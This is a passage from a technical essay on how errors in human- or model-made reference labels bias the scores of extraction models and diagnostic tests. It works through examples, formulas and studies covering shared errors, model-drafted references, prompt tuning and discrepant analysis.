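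The law firm can use this to decide which reference errors to pay to correct. If a second paralegal raised the reference's sensitivity from 90% to 99%, the model's observed precision would rise to 83.1%, close to its true value, but its observed sensitivity would still be only 82.4%. If the firm instead re-read the contracts that the first paralegal had marked, and so cut the reference's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, observed sensitivity would rise to 96.0% and observed precision would stay at about 75%. The second option involves re-reading 55 contracts rather than 1,000.

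Reference errors can also make precision look too high. Of Foody's 1,000 items, 100 are positive. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, and the reference's are both 90%. Observed sensitivity is only 50%, but observed precision is 35%, above the true 31%, because some of the classifier's many false positives match the reference's by chance. In the contract example, observed precision would exceed true precision only if true precision were below about 9%.

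### Why rare fields suffer most

The table uses the same error rates as the contract example and changes only how common the clause is. The model's true sensitivity is 98% and its true specificity is 99% in every row.

| Prevalence | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity | Observed precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 99.0% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 96.6% | 86.5% | 96.1% |
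| 5% | 81.1% | 98.5% | 75.5% | 83.8% |
| 1% | 47.2% | 98.9% | 45.3% | 49.7% |

At a prevalence of 1%, ten of 1,000 contracts have the clause. The paralegal finds nine of them and wrongly marks about ten of the other 990. More than half of the entries in the reference are false, so a model that finds nearly every real clause appears to miss about half of the clauses in the reference. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same pattern for medical tests, where the bias in sensitivity shrinks and the bias in specificity grows as prevalence rises.

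Evaluators often report sensitivity and specificity because neither depends on prevalence when the reference is perfect, but both do when it has errors. Two studies that use the same model and equally careful annotators can therefore report very different sensitivities if the clause is rarer in one collection than in the other.

Combining the counts into a single number doesn't protect a score from reference errors. Some researchers recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient for unbalanced data because it uses all four counts and runs from −1 to 1. In the contract example, it falls from 0.90 to 0.77, about as much as F1. Foody found that it can drop to nearly zero for a good classifier when positives are very rare or very common.

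*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, using a language model to label a daily sample. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positive labels are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall above a set level. If half the positive labels in a reference set were false, a perfect model would have an observed sensitivity of about 50%.

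The risk of false positives in the reference varies by field. Annotators who copy values from a page probably skip a purchase order number more often than they invent one. False positives are more likely when the annotator has to make a judgement, such as whether a contract restricts competition, or when software has filled in the reference.

### Errors compound across fields

Under document accuracy, one wrong reference answer fails a perfect output. If each field's reference answer is right with probability r, independently of the others, a perfect model's expected score on documents with n fields is r^n. With 20 fields and a 2% reference error rate per field, that is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

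| Fields per document | 1% reference error | 2% reference error | 5% reference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 8% |

Real models score lower still. A model that gets 99% of fields right would extract 82% of 20-field documents without a mistake, but the same 2% reference error rate would reduce its measured document accuracy to about 55%.

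These figures assume that errors are independent, which is only sometimes true. Goh and Mueller's model results allow a rough check. On their financial texts, which have seven fields each, GPT-5 matched 94.9% of fields. With independent errors, 69% of documents would be perfect, and the actual figure was 70%. On personal information, with 56 fields per document, it matched 97.9% of fields, which would make 30% of documents perfect under the same assumption, but 46% were. The errors in the second set must be concentrated in fewer documents.

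Reference errors can bunch in the same way, for example when a tired annotator makes several mistakes in one contract. In 1,000 documents with 20 fields each, a 2% error rate means 400 wrong answers. If these are scattered at random, about a third of the documents contain at least one. If they always came in groups of four, only 100 documents would contain errors, and the ceiling on document accuracy would be 90% instead of 67%. An evaluator who wants to report document accuracy should therefore count how many reference documents contain any error, because the error rate per field doesn't determine that number.

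### A larger test set doesn't remove the bias

A score usually comes with a confidence interval, which shows how much the score could vary with the sample of items tested. It doesn't show whether the reference is right. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) distinguishes random errors, which balance out when a study is repeated, from bias, which doesn't.

If a model reads invoice totals with a true accuracy of 98% and the reference is right on 97% of them, the expected score is 95.1%. The table gives a typical 95% interval around that score.

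| Items tested | 95% interval | Contains the true 98%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.8% to 99.3% | yes |
| 1,000 | 93.7% to 96.4% | no |
| 10,000 | 94.6% to 95.5% | no |

The largest test gives the most precise estimate of how often the model agrees with the reference. The smallest test's range includes the true accuracy only because it is so wide. With a fixed amount of labelling time, labelling ten times as many invoices just as carelessly makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong figure, while spending some of that time checking the labels would bring the figure closer to the truth. Dobi and colleagues likewise find that labelling more items doesn't make their measurements more convincing when label quality is the limit.

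### When reference error can be ignored

If both error rates are small, the observed error rate is roughly the model's error rate plus the reference's. Reference errors matter little if they are much rarer than the model's, so a reference that is good enough for one model can be useless for a better one. The table uses a reference with a 2% error rate and a field with many possible values.

| Model's true error rate | Observed error rate | Share of apparent errors where the model was right |
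|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6% | 7% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 49% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |

In *TamilEOT*, the evaluators can ignore the label errors for now. The best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points below the labels' estimated accuracy of 97.1%. If the errors are independent, the model's true accuracy is about 88%, so label errors lower its score by only about two points. The 97.1% estimate comes from 197 clips that one person checked, and three of that person's verdicts turned out to be wrong. But the labels would have to be far worse than estimated to change the conclusion that the model has a lot of room to improve.

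Strong models are increasingly more accurate than the references used to score them. *Self-Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system that extracts facts from millions of biomedical papers, and compares it with four human-curated databases. One of them, B3DB, records whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. Starling had at least three extractions for 1,086 of its molecules, and most of the extractions agreed with the database for 770 of these, or 71%. Reviewers then read the papers behind the other 316. They found the database wrong on 214 molecules and Starling wrong on 20, and judged the literature ambiguous on 78.

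Starling's accuracy would have been 71% if scored against B3DB, but the reviewers' findings suggest that it was above 90%. Across the four databases, the reviewers confirmed database errors on 5.5% to 19.7% of molecules and Starling errors on 0% to 1.8%. The comparison is somewhat biased in Starling's favor because the reviewers worked from papers that Starling had found and didn't check the molecules on which it agreed with the database. Starling's answer for each molecule was also a majority of several extractions, which is easier to get right than a single value. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the curated databases were probably less accurate than Starling.

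When many models disagree with a reference on the same item, the reference may be less accurate than the models. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had language models extract measurements of calcium binding from 18 articles. Nearly all the models disagreed with the existing dataset in the same places, which exposed a wrong conversion factor, a temperature recorded as 25°C instead of room temperature, and magnesium concentrations attached to the wrong measurements.

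How much reference error an evaluator can tolerate also depends on the decision. A reference that is right on 97% of items is accurate enough for choosing between models with accuracies of 80% and 90%. It can't show that a model meets a contract's requirement of 98%, because even a perfect model would score about 97%.

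## When the model and the reference make the same mistakes

Reference errors that are independent of the model's errors lower a good model's score, because the model loses a mark wherever the reference is wrong. Errors that the model and the reference share raise the score, because a wrong output that matches the reference is marked correct.

### Three models and one reference

Suppose an evaluator tests three models on 1,000 yes/no items, such as whether a contract is signed, and the reference is wrong on 50 of them. Models A and B are each wrong on 50 items, and model C on 30. The errors of A and C are independent of the reference's, but B repeats 40 of the reference's 50 errors.

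| Model | Items wrong | Wrong where the reference is also wrong | Observed score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2.5 on average | 90.5% | 95% |
| B | 50 | 40 | 98.0% | 95% |
| C | 30 | 1.5 on average | 92.3% | 97% |

Let m be the model's error rate, e the reference's error rate and s the share of items on which both are wrong. Then

observed score = 1 − m − e + 2s

A shared error counts twice because the model's mistake and the reference's mistake would each have caused a mismatch if they had occurred separately. The formula also holds for fields with many possible values if the model and the reference give the same wrong value, such as the sum before tax.

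A and B are equally accurate but score 7.5 points apart. C makes 40% fewer errors than B but scores almost six points lower, so an evaluator who trusted the ranking would choose the wrong model. B would need to share only 12 errors with the reference to overtake C.

B's score is also above the 95% ceiling for models with independent errors. B differs from the reference on only 20 items, and the reference is wrong on 50, so B must have repeated at least 30 of the reference's errors. A model can also share errors with the reference and still score below the ceiling. If it repeated 15 of the reference's errors and made 35 of its own, it would score 93%, which looks unremarkable but is 2.5 points above A's score for the same accuracy.

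### Limits on the true error rate

An evaluator who doesn't know how many errors are shared can still put limits on the model's true error rate. If d is the share of items on which the output and the reference differ, then

|d − e| ≤ true error rate ≤ d + e

With d = 8% and e = 5%, 1,000 items contain 80 mismatches and 50 reference errors. At best, the model was right on all 50 items where the reference was wrong, so those account for 50 of the mismatches and the model was wrong on only the other 30. At worst, the model was wrong on all 80 mismatches and also repeated all 50 reference errors, for a total of 130 errors. The model's true error rate is therefore between 3% and 13%. Assuming independent errors on a yes/no field gives about 3.3%, which is near the favourable end of that range.

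For the three models above, the ranges are 4.5% to 14.5% for A, 3% to 7% for B and 2.7% to 12.7% for C. Each range contains the model's true error rate, but the ranges overlap too much to show which model is best. Testing more items doesn't narrow them, because their width depends on the reference error rate. If the reference were wrong on only 1% of items, a mismatch rate of 8% would put the true error rate between 7% and 9%.

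Sensitivity and specificity have similar ranges. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a common situation in hospitals, where evaluators test image-reading software against labels that a language model extracted from radiologists' reports. They created 10,000 artificial cases, set the accuracy of the labels and the software, and calculated the observed scores when the two sets of errors overlapped as much as possible and as little as possible. In one example, 30% of patients have the disease, the labels have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the software has 80% for both. The middle row of the table comes from the formulas for independent errors.

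| Overlap between the errors | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 61.8% | 74.2% |
| Independent | 67.6% | 77.3% |
| As much as possible | 91.2% | 89.4% |

The paper reports the best case as 81.6% and 95.2%, but these figures use the software's totals as denominators. The figures in the table use the labels' totals, as the paper's own definition requires.

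Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random trials for each setting and report a consistent downward bias. At 10% prevalence, labels with 90% specificity cut a perfect model's observed sensitivity to about 53%. (The abstract gives 53% for labels with 95% specificity, where the figure would be 69%.) But the trials generate the model's errors independently of the labels' errors, and the downward bias depends on that choice. At 10% prevalence, a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity, scored against labels with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, has an observed sensitivity of about 65% if the errors are independent. If they aren't, it can be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

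Assuming independent errors is fairly reasonable for the hospitals, since the software looks at the scan and the language model reads the report. In document extraction, the annotator and the model read the same page, so they are more likely to make mistakes in the same places.

Shared errors distort a comparison most when one model shares more of the reference's errors than the other. If two models repeat the same 20 reference errors, both gain the same number of points and the gap between them doesn't change. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated comparisons of two medical tests against an imperfect reference. The bias in the difference between the tests' sensitivities or specificities was fairly small in realistic settings. It was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's,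 like model B's, and the other test's were not, like model A's. Menten and Lesaffre also found that odds ratios gave more biased comparisons than simple differences, even when no errors were correlated.

### References that a model helped to write

The model's answers and the reference can contain the same error even when they were produced independently. For example, both may record a badly scanned 3 as an 8. Other shared errors arise because a model helped make the reference.

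*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) scored 21 models on questions about texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. According to the main text, people wrote the reference answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash cross-checked them. According to an appendix, Gemini 2.5 Flash also drafted the answers for the 5,000 text records, and a reviewer accepted or edited the drafts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models scored. It came fourth overall, fourth on text with 82.2% of values correct, and first on transcripts with 23.7%, ahead of GLM-4.7 with 21.9%.

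These rankings don't show whether drafting the reference answers helped the model's score. Its successor, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, came 15th overall, which might be because the reference favours the older model. But the newer model also broke the required format more often, and the benchmark gives no credit for values in such outputs. The top four models on text are within 0.8 points of one another, so even a slight advantage could change their order. Singh and colleagues could measure the advantage by having people answer a few hundred of the questions without a draft and scoring the models on those questions alone.

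They also had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each record for accuracy and quality, and discarded records that scored below 60 out of 100. Of 500 candidate documents for the scanned set, 209 remained after this and the earlier steps. A filter like this might favour Gemini models even if every remaining answer is right, because when Gemini misreads a document, it can mistake a correct reference answer for a bad one and cause the document to be discarded.

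Other reference sets rely on drafts even more. *PAP_NER* (2026) calls its collection of labelled Vietnamese administrative documents a "Gold Standard", but reports that rules and word lists automated half of the labelling and commercial language models a further 30%.

A tool can also influence the reference by limiting what annotators see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) checked whether films, toys and businesses recommended by language models existed in a given catalogue. An annotator saw each title next to several catalogue entries and marked the one that matched. In an early round, the matching program under test chose those entries. When it missed the right entry, the annotator never saw it, so the program and the reference both recorded the item as nonexistent. The program's measured recall was exactly 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most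 errors.

Ravikumar discarded those labels and drew the entries from a separate index, although part of that index used the same kind of text similarity as the programs under test. The same problem would arise if an extraction team let a model highlight the relevant passages for its annotators. If the model missed a purchase order number in the footer, the annotators would probably miss it too.

### Annotators who start from a suggested answer

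Human review removes only some of the errors in a model's draft. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. On each screen, participants saw a value "according to the AI" and were asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and made some wrong on purpose.

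Participants caught 82% of values with mistyped digits and 77% of values from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke one of the rules in the instructions, such as which emissions to count. They also rejected some correct values. In one table, participants had to know two ways to report emissions from purchased electricity to recognize the right answer, and only 21% accepted it.

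A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, and neither did seeing three wrong suggestions at the start. People who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect. Those with a more favourable view of AI let more errors through. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. People starting from a blank form might have misapplied the same rules.

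For scoring, the kind of error that survives review matters as much as the number. A model that misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it the same way each time. Suppose a model with 95% accuracy drafts 1,000 reference answers, and half of its 50 errors are slips and half are misapplied rules. Reviewers who caught them at about the rates that Beck and colleagues measured would leave 5 slips and 17 misapplied rules. If they introduced no new errors, the model would match the finished reference on 972 answers and score 97.2%. A second model with 96% accuracy and independent errors would score only about 93.9%.

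Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) measured how much suggested labels can change a score. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, workers decided which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to each of 200 excerpts. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and the majority's choice became the reference. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or by Llama 3.1, an open model, and one group saw none.

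| Model scored | F1 against unaided workers | F1 against workers who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Both columns use the same model outputs, and only the reference differs. The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

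Neither 0.47 nor 0.79 measures GPT-4's accuracy, because the themes are open to interpretation, unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and some suggestions may have been better than what the workers would have chosen. An invoice total leaves much less room for influence, so the effect is probably smaller for most extraction fields.

Suggestions also make agreement among annotators, a common check on quality, less informative, because five people who follow the same suggestion provide much less evidence than five who reach the same answer separately. Without suggestions, all five workers chose the same label as GPT-4 for only 8% of its labels. This rose to 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance.

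### Drafts that favour other models too

The simplest precaution is to draft the reference with a model that isn't in the test. An older experiment on grammar shows that this removes only part of the bias. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) compared two parsers, programs that work out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. They made three references for 360 sentences written by learners of English. For one, a person labelled each sentence from scratch and another person reviewed it. For each of the other two, people corrected the output of one of the parsers without knowing where it came from. The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser matched the reference.

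| How people made the reference | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| By correcting Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| By correcting RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers tied on the reference that people wrote from scratch. Each led by about four points on the reference made from its own output. Each also gained two to three points on the reference made from the other's output, probably because both parsers had learned from the same labelled sentences and made some of the same choices. The annotators had months of training and practice, so inexperience doesn't explain the effect.

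Other judges then compared the references wherever they differed, without knowing which was which, and preferred the labels written from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases. Where both parsers gave the same label and the unaided annotators gave a different one, the judges were nearly evenly split on two of the three kinds of label. Some of the gain shared by both parsers may therefore have been deserved.

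Large language models may have more in common than these parsers did, since developers train them on much of the same text. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unaided people. A reference drafted by GPT-4 would therefore probably favour Llama too, and disadvantage a system that worked more like people do.

Models trained on annotators' labels can learn the annotators' errors even when no drafts are used. For example, systems trained on DocRED learned to leave out relations, as its labels did.

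### The case for using drafts anyway

Drafts from a model can make a reference more accurate. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks from clinical trial reports, half of them with a draft from a specialized model called LEADS. They were right on 85% of tasks with the drafts and 80% without, and took 83 seconds per task instead of 114. With only two people, the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. In another trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (2026), every answer was right with or without a model's help, but there were only 9 and 11 answers to compare.

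Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, also studied people who corrected a parser's output. Drafts from an accurate parser made the work faster and more consistent without reducing its quality. This result differs from the judges' preferences in the study by Berzak and colleagues, perhaps partly because the drafts were accurate.

Experts may also be harder to influence than online workers. In *Digital Registrar* (2026), two pathologists edited a language model's drafts of cancer records, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The two pathologists agreed closely (kappa 0.84). When they annotated 196 of the cases again without the drafts, their agreement barely changed, and it was identical in 72 of 93 comparisons. This suggests that the drafts didn't create the agreement. But the test compared the pathologists with each other,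 not with the model, and they had already seen the drafts for these cases, so it can't rule out that both had moved towards the model's answers.

A reference drafted by a model is unsuitable for ranking that model, even if it is clearly more accurate than one annotated unaided. In the example above, the reviewed drafts contain 22 errors in 1,000, while an unaided annotator might make 50 independent errors. But against the unaided reference, the drafting model would score about 90.3% and its more accurate rival 91.2%, which is the right order, and scoring against the reviewed drafts reverses it. A hospital that wants the best registry should probably use the reviewed drafts, then score models on a smaller set that people annotated without them.

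Reviewers can also extract the data themselves before they see the model's output, as they did in *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* (2026), a review of psychological treatments that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. This takes more time than correcting the model's draft, but it leaves a record of what each person thought before seeing the model's answer.

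### Prompts tuned against the reference

A model can also pick up the reference's errors through its prompt. Developers usually look at the items where the output and the reference differ, reword the prompt and test again. If the reference is wrong on some of these items, the new wording can lead the model to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a reference set covers 1,000 invoices, and an annotator recorded the sum before tax as the total on all 50 from one supplier. A model that read every total correctly would score 95%. Telling the model to use the sum before tax for that supplier would raise its score to 100% but lower its accuracy to 95%. The instruction would be right if the buyer defined "total" that way, so the developer has to check the field's definition and the page before deciding whether to correct the model or the reference.

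The usual safeguard is to tune the prompt on some documents and report the score on others. This reveals prompts that fit only the documents used to write them. But if the same person annotated both sets of invoices, the supplier's totals are wrong in both, and the misleading instruction also raises the score on the new documents. An evaluator could detect such repeated mistakes by having a second annotator who hasn't seen the prompt or the earlier answers label some of the new documents.

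Some studies include the tuning documents in the score. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (2025) assessed extraction from 24 articles, three of which the pipeline's developers had used for prompt engineering. If all the articles had the same number of fields, a pipeline that got every field right in those three and 80% right in the other 21 would have an overall accuracy of 82.5%. But the effect can be negligible. Ravikumar used two of the 201 human-labelled items as examples in the judge's prompt, and reports that excluding them lowered the judge's F1 only from 0.904 to 0.902.

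## Re-checking the disagreements

Evaluators who suspect errors in their reference answers rarely have time to re-read every document. Most re-check only the items where the model's output and the reference differ. They decide which answer is right, correct the reference where it was wrong and score the model again. For example, if an invoice is dated 14 March but the reference has 14 May, a model that returned 14 March is marked wrong until someone checks the invoice and corrects the reference.

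Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 36 studies of treatments for sepsis in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*. Their reference was data that members of a guideline group had extracted by hand. Whenever the evaluation exposed a gap or mistake in the reference, they went back to the original publication and updated it. Checking mismatches is an efficient way to find bad labels, because at least one of the two answers needs explaining. But it misses every item on which the model and the reference gave the same wrong answer, because nobody re-checks the items where they agree.

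### What a second look misses

Models A, B and C from the previous section show how much this matters. B repeated 40 of the reference's 50 errors, while A and C made their errors independently of the reference's. Suppose a reviewer who never makes mistakes re-reads the items where each model disagrees with the reference, and corrects the reference before rescoring that model.

| Model | True accuracy | First score | Score after re-checking |
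|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| B | 95% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| C | 97% | 92.3% | 97.2% |

Re-checking brings A and C almost exactly to their true accuracy. B had only 20 mismatches to begin with, and the reviewer decides ten of them in its favour. The 40 errors that B shares with the reference stay hidden, so its score goes from three points too high to four. If s is the share of items on which the model and the reference make the same mistake, then

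score after re-checking = true accuracy + s

The first score could be too low or too high. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the repaired score can be too high but not too low. It also can't be lower than the first score, because the reviewer can change a mismatch to a match but doesn't re-check matches.

The corrected reference is also unfair to other models. If the evaluator reviews only B's mismatches and then scores C against the result, C gets about 93%, because the 40 errors left in the reference all match B's answers. Reviewing every item on which any of the three models differs from the reference would expose nearly all 50 errors, and B's score would fall to 95%. The reviewer would have to read fewer than 200 of the 1,000 items. This broader review works only because A and C make different mistakes from B.

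### The care-home study

People who have recently lived in a long-term care facility are more likely to carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria, so hospitals want to identify them on arrival. Often the only record of the stay is in the free text of the admission note. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each note showed that the patient had stayed in such a facility in the previous year, and scored its answers against human readings of the same notes.

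Research assistants at Johns Hopkins Hospital read 1,067 notes, one assistant to each note, and marked 48 patients as exposed. The model flagged 86 patients, including 45 of the 48. This gave it 41 false positives and 3 false negatives, for a sensitivity of 94% and a precision of 52%.

One result had already hinted that the assistants' labels were part of the problem. With an earlier version of the prompt, the model's precision was 40% at Hopkins but 78% at 12 University of Maryland hospitals, where two of the researchers had read the notes themselves. But the patients also differed, since everyone in the Hopkins sample had been in intensive care.

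Goodman and colleagues then re-read the 44 notes on which the model and the assistants disagreed. The assistants had been wrong on 35 of the 41 false positives and 2 of the 3 false negatives. The second column of figures below uses corrected labels for those 37 notes. The third also shows what the figures would be if 1% of the 978 notes that both the model and the assistants had marked as negative were missed cases.

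| | First scoring | 37 labels corrected | Also 1% of agreed negatives wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 41 | 6 | 6 |
| False negatives | 3 | 1 | about 11 |
| Model's precision | 52% | 93% | 93% |
| Model's sensitivity | 94% | 99% | about 88% |
| Cases the assistants found | 48 of 48 | 46 of 81 | 46 of about 91 |

Goodman and colleagues published the first scoring and the number of human errors. The corrected figures are calculated from those counts and don't appear in their paper. They did not adjust their estimates because they had re-read only the discordant notes, but they note that doing so would have raised the model's specificity above the 96% they report.

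Hidden errors could distort sensitivity much more than precision. Precision depends only on the 86 notes that the model flagged, and 41 of those have been re-read. Re-reading the other 45 would take under two hours at the assistants' pace of 2.5 minutes per note. Sensitivity also depends on 978 notes that nobody has re-read, and because true cases are rare, finding ten more among them would change it substantially.

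The 1% is an assumption, and there is some reason to expect a lower figure. The model caught 45 of the 46 real cases that the assistants found. If it caught the same share of the cases they overlooked, its 35 extra finds would include nearly all of them, and less than one case would remain hidden on average. But notes that are hard for an assistant are probably hard for the model too. The two cases it missed at the Maryland hospitals involved a facility's acronym and an informal name for a care home, either of which a hurried reader could easily miss.

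The comparison between the model and the assistants is more reliable. When they agree on a note, both are right or both are wrong, so shared errors don't affect the difference between them. On the 44 notes where they disagreed, the model was right 37 times and the assistants 7 times, so the model was right on 30 more of the 1,067 notes. This assumes the second reading was fair, but the researchers also checked the model's written explanations for these notes, so they probably knew which answer was the model's.

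### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers argued about this repair in the 1990s, when laboratories began to test for chlamydia by amplifying the bacterium's DNA. The usual reference was culture, growing the bacterium from a sample. Culture almost never reports an infection that isn't there, but it misses many real ones, and those counted as false positives when the new tests detected them.

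Most evaluators responded by running a further test on the samples where culture and the new test disagreed, and revising the results. They called this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. Alula Hadgu criticized it in *The Lancet* in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996). Some defenders replied that at least its specificity estimates had little bias. In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), Hadgu used a typical published example to argue that the method could substantially overstate both sensitivity and specificity. Hadgu's more basic objection in that article was that a new test should never help decide who has the disease.

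In its 2002 laboratory guidelines, *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explains that discrepant analysis biases sensitivity upwards, because the result of the new test determines which samples get the extra test. It also describes a problem with the extra test. In many evaluations, this was a variant of the new test, run by the manufacturer, and it used the same amplification method on a different stretch of DNA. Evaluations that settled disagreements this way reported specificities above 99%. Those that settled them with a different kind of test, or used culture alone, reported 94.1% to 99.5%.

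That gap matters for a rare infection. In the CDC's example, where 2% of people are infected, about 63% of positive results are correct if the test's specificity is 99%. If the specificity were 95%, about 26% would be correct.

The critics were right about discrepant analysis, but the amplification tests still outperformed the tests they replaced when evaluated without it. The CDC relied on such evaluations for its 2002 guidelines. In a five-centre study with culture as the independent reference, two amplification tests found 12 and 20 percentage points more of the infections than an older DNA test without amplification.

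The FDA had asked its advisers about discrepant results in 1998, and they became a main subject of its 2007 guidance. The guidance uses a made-up study of 220 people in which the truth is known. The new test and an older, imperfect one disagree on nine people. A perfect third test, run on those nine people, agrees with the new test on eight of them. The table compares the resulting figures.

| New test | Scored against the older test | After resolving the nine disagreements | Truth |
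|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Resolving the disagreements with a third test brought the specificity closer to the truth but moved the sensitivity much further away. The first two tests agreed on 211 people and were both wrong on seven of them, including six who had the condition and tested negative twice. The third test was perfect, but nobody used it on those seven people.

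The guidance adds that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Here, coin flips would on average settle four or five of the nine cases in the new test's favor, raising overall agreement from 95.9% to about 98%. A higher score after a review is therefore no evidence that the reviewers were right.

The FDA advises against presenting the revised table. It recommends reporting the original comparison and showing any retest results separately. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, also finds that discrepancy analysis is typically not recommended because it is biased, though researchers have proposed modified versions.

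### What the reviewer knows

In extraction studies, the person who settles a disagreement often knows which answer came from the model and may have read the model's reasons. This can add a second bias in the model's favour, just as starting from a model's draft can bias annotators.

*Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials in rheumatology. For each abstract, two people recorded whether the treatment was a drug and how many patients were randomized, and a third settled any differences. Eight small open models did the same tasks. When at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human one, a fourth reviewer checked again, with access to the models' justifications. The researchers called the revised labels a "platinum standard" and scored both the models and the original human labels against them.

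| Task | Labels re-checked | Labels changed | Human labels kept | Accuracy of the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or not | 88 | 38 | 50 | 96.3% |
| Number of patients | 45 | 18 | 27 | 98.3% |

The fourth reviewer kept the human label more often than not, even after seeing the models' reasons. This suggests the reviewer wasn't simply deferring to the models, though it doesn't show how many of the 56 changes a blind reviewer would have made. In the drug task, all but one of the 38 changes went from "drug" to "not a drug". Careless errors would have gone in both directions, so most of these changes probably came from different views of what counts as a drug.

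Courvoisier and colleagues conclude that several combinations of models did better than the human standard. When four of five models had to agree, for example, the median accuracy was 97.8% on the drug task and 99.2% on patient numbers. But these figures cover only the abstracts on which four models agreed, 87% and 90% of the total, while the human figures cover all 1,020. The researchers also looked for human errors only where models had outvoted the human label, so an abstract that the people and the models all got wrong counts as correct for both.

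The study also found that the first two reviewers had disagreed with each other in the vast majority of cases where the models contradicted the human label. This suggests it is better to re-check the items the reviewers disagreed on. An evaluator who keeps both original answers can do this before running any model, so the choice of items doesn't depend on the system under test.

Other evaluators have hidden the source of each answer from the people who judge it. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a system that screens articles and extracts data for reviews of medical research. For the extraction test, its developers built the reference through blinded adjudication of the data the original reviewers had extracted from 495 studies. On 4,495 data points, otto-SR was correct on 93.1% and graduate-level researchers on 79.7%. An adjudicator who doesn't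 know which answer is the model's can't deliberately favour it, which makes the 13-point gap more convincing.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) also used blinded adjudicators. In six ongoing reviews, one team extracted data in the usual way, while another had a version of Claude extract the data first and a person check it. The two methods gave the same answer on 77.2% of 9,341 data elements.

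| | Claude with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Because the adjudicators were blind, the two-point difference in accuracy is fairly trustworthy, but the accuracy figures may be too high. The error rates of 9.0% and 11.0% add up to less than the 22.8% of elements on which the methods differed, so every counted error could have come from a disagreement. Blinding keeps adjudicators from favouring one method, but it doesn't help them find values that both methods missed. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that using a model can improve accuracy, while the journal version concluded more cautiously that it may be a viable and more efficient alternative.

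### Leaving the reference alone

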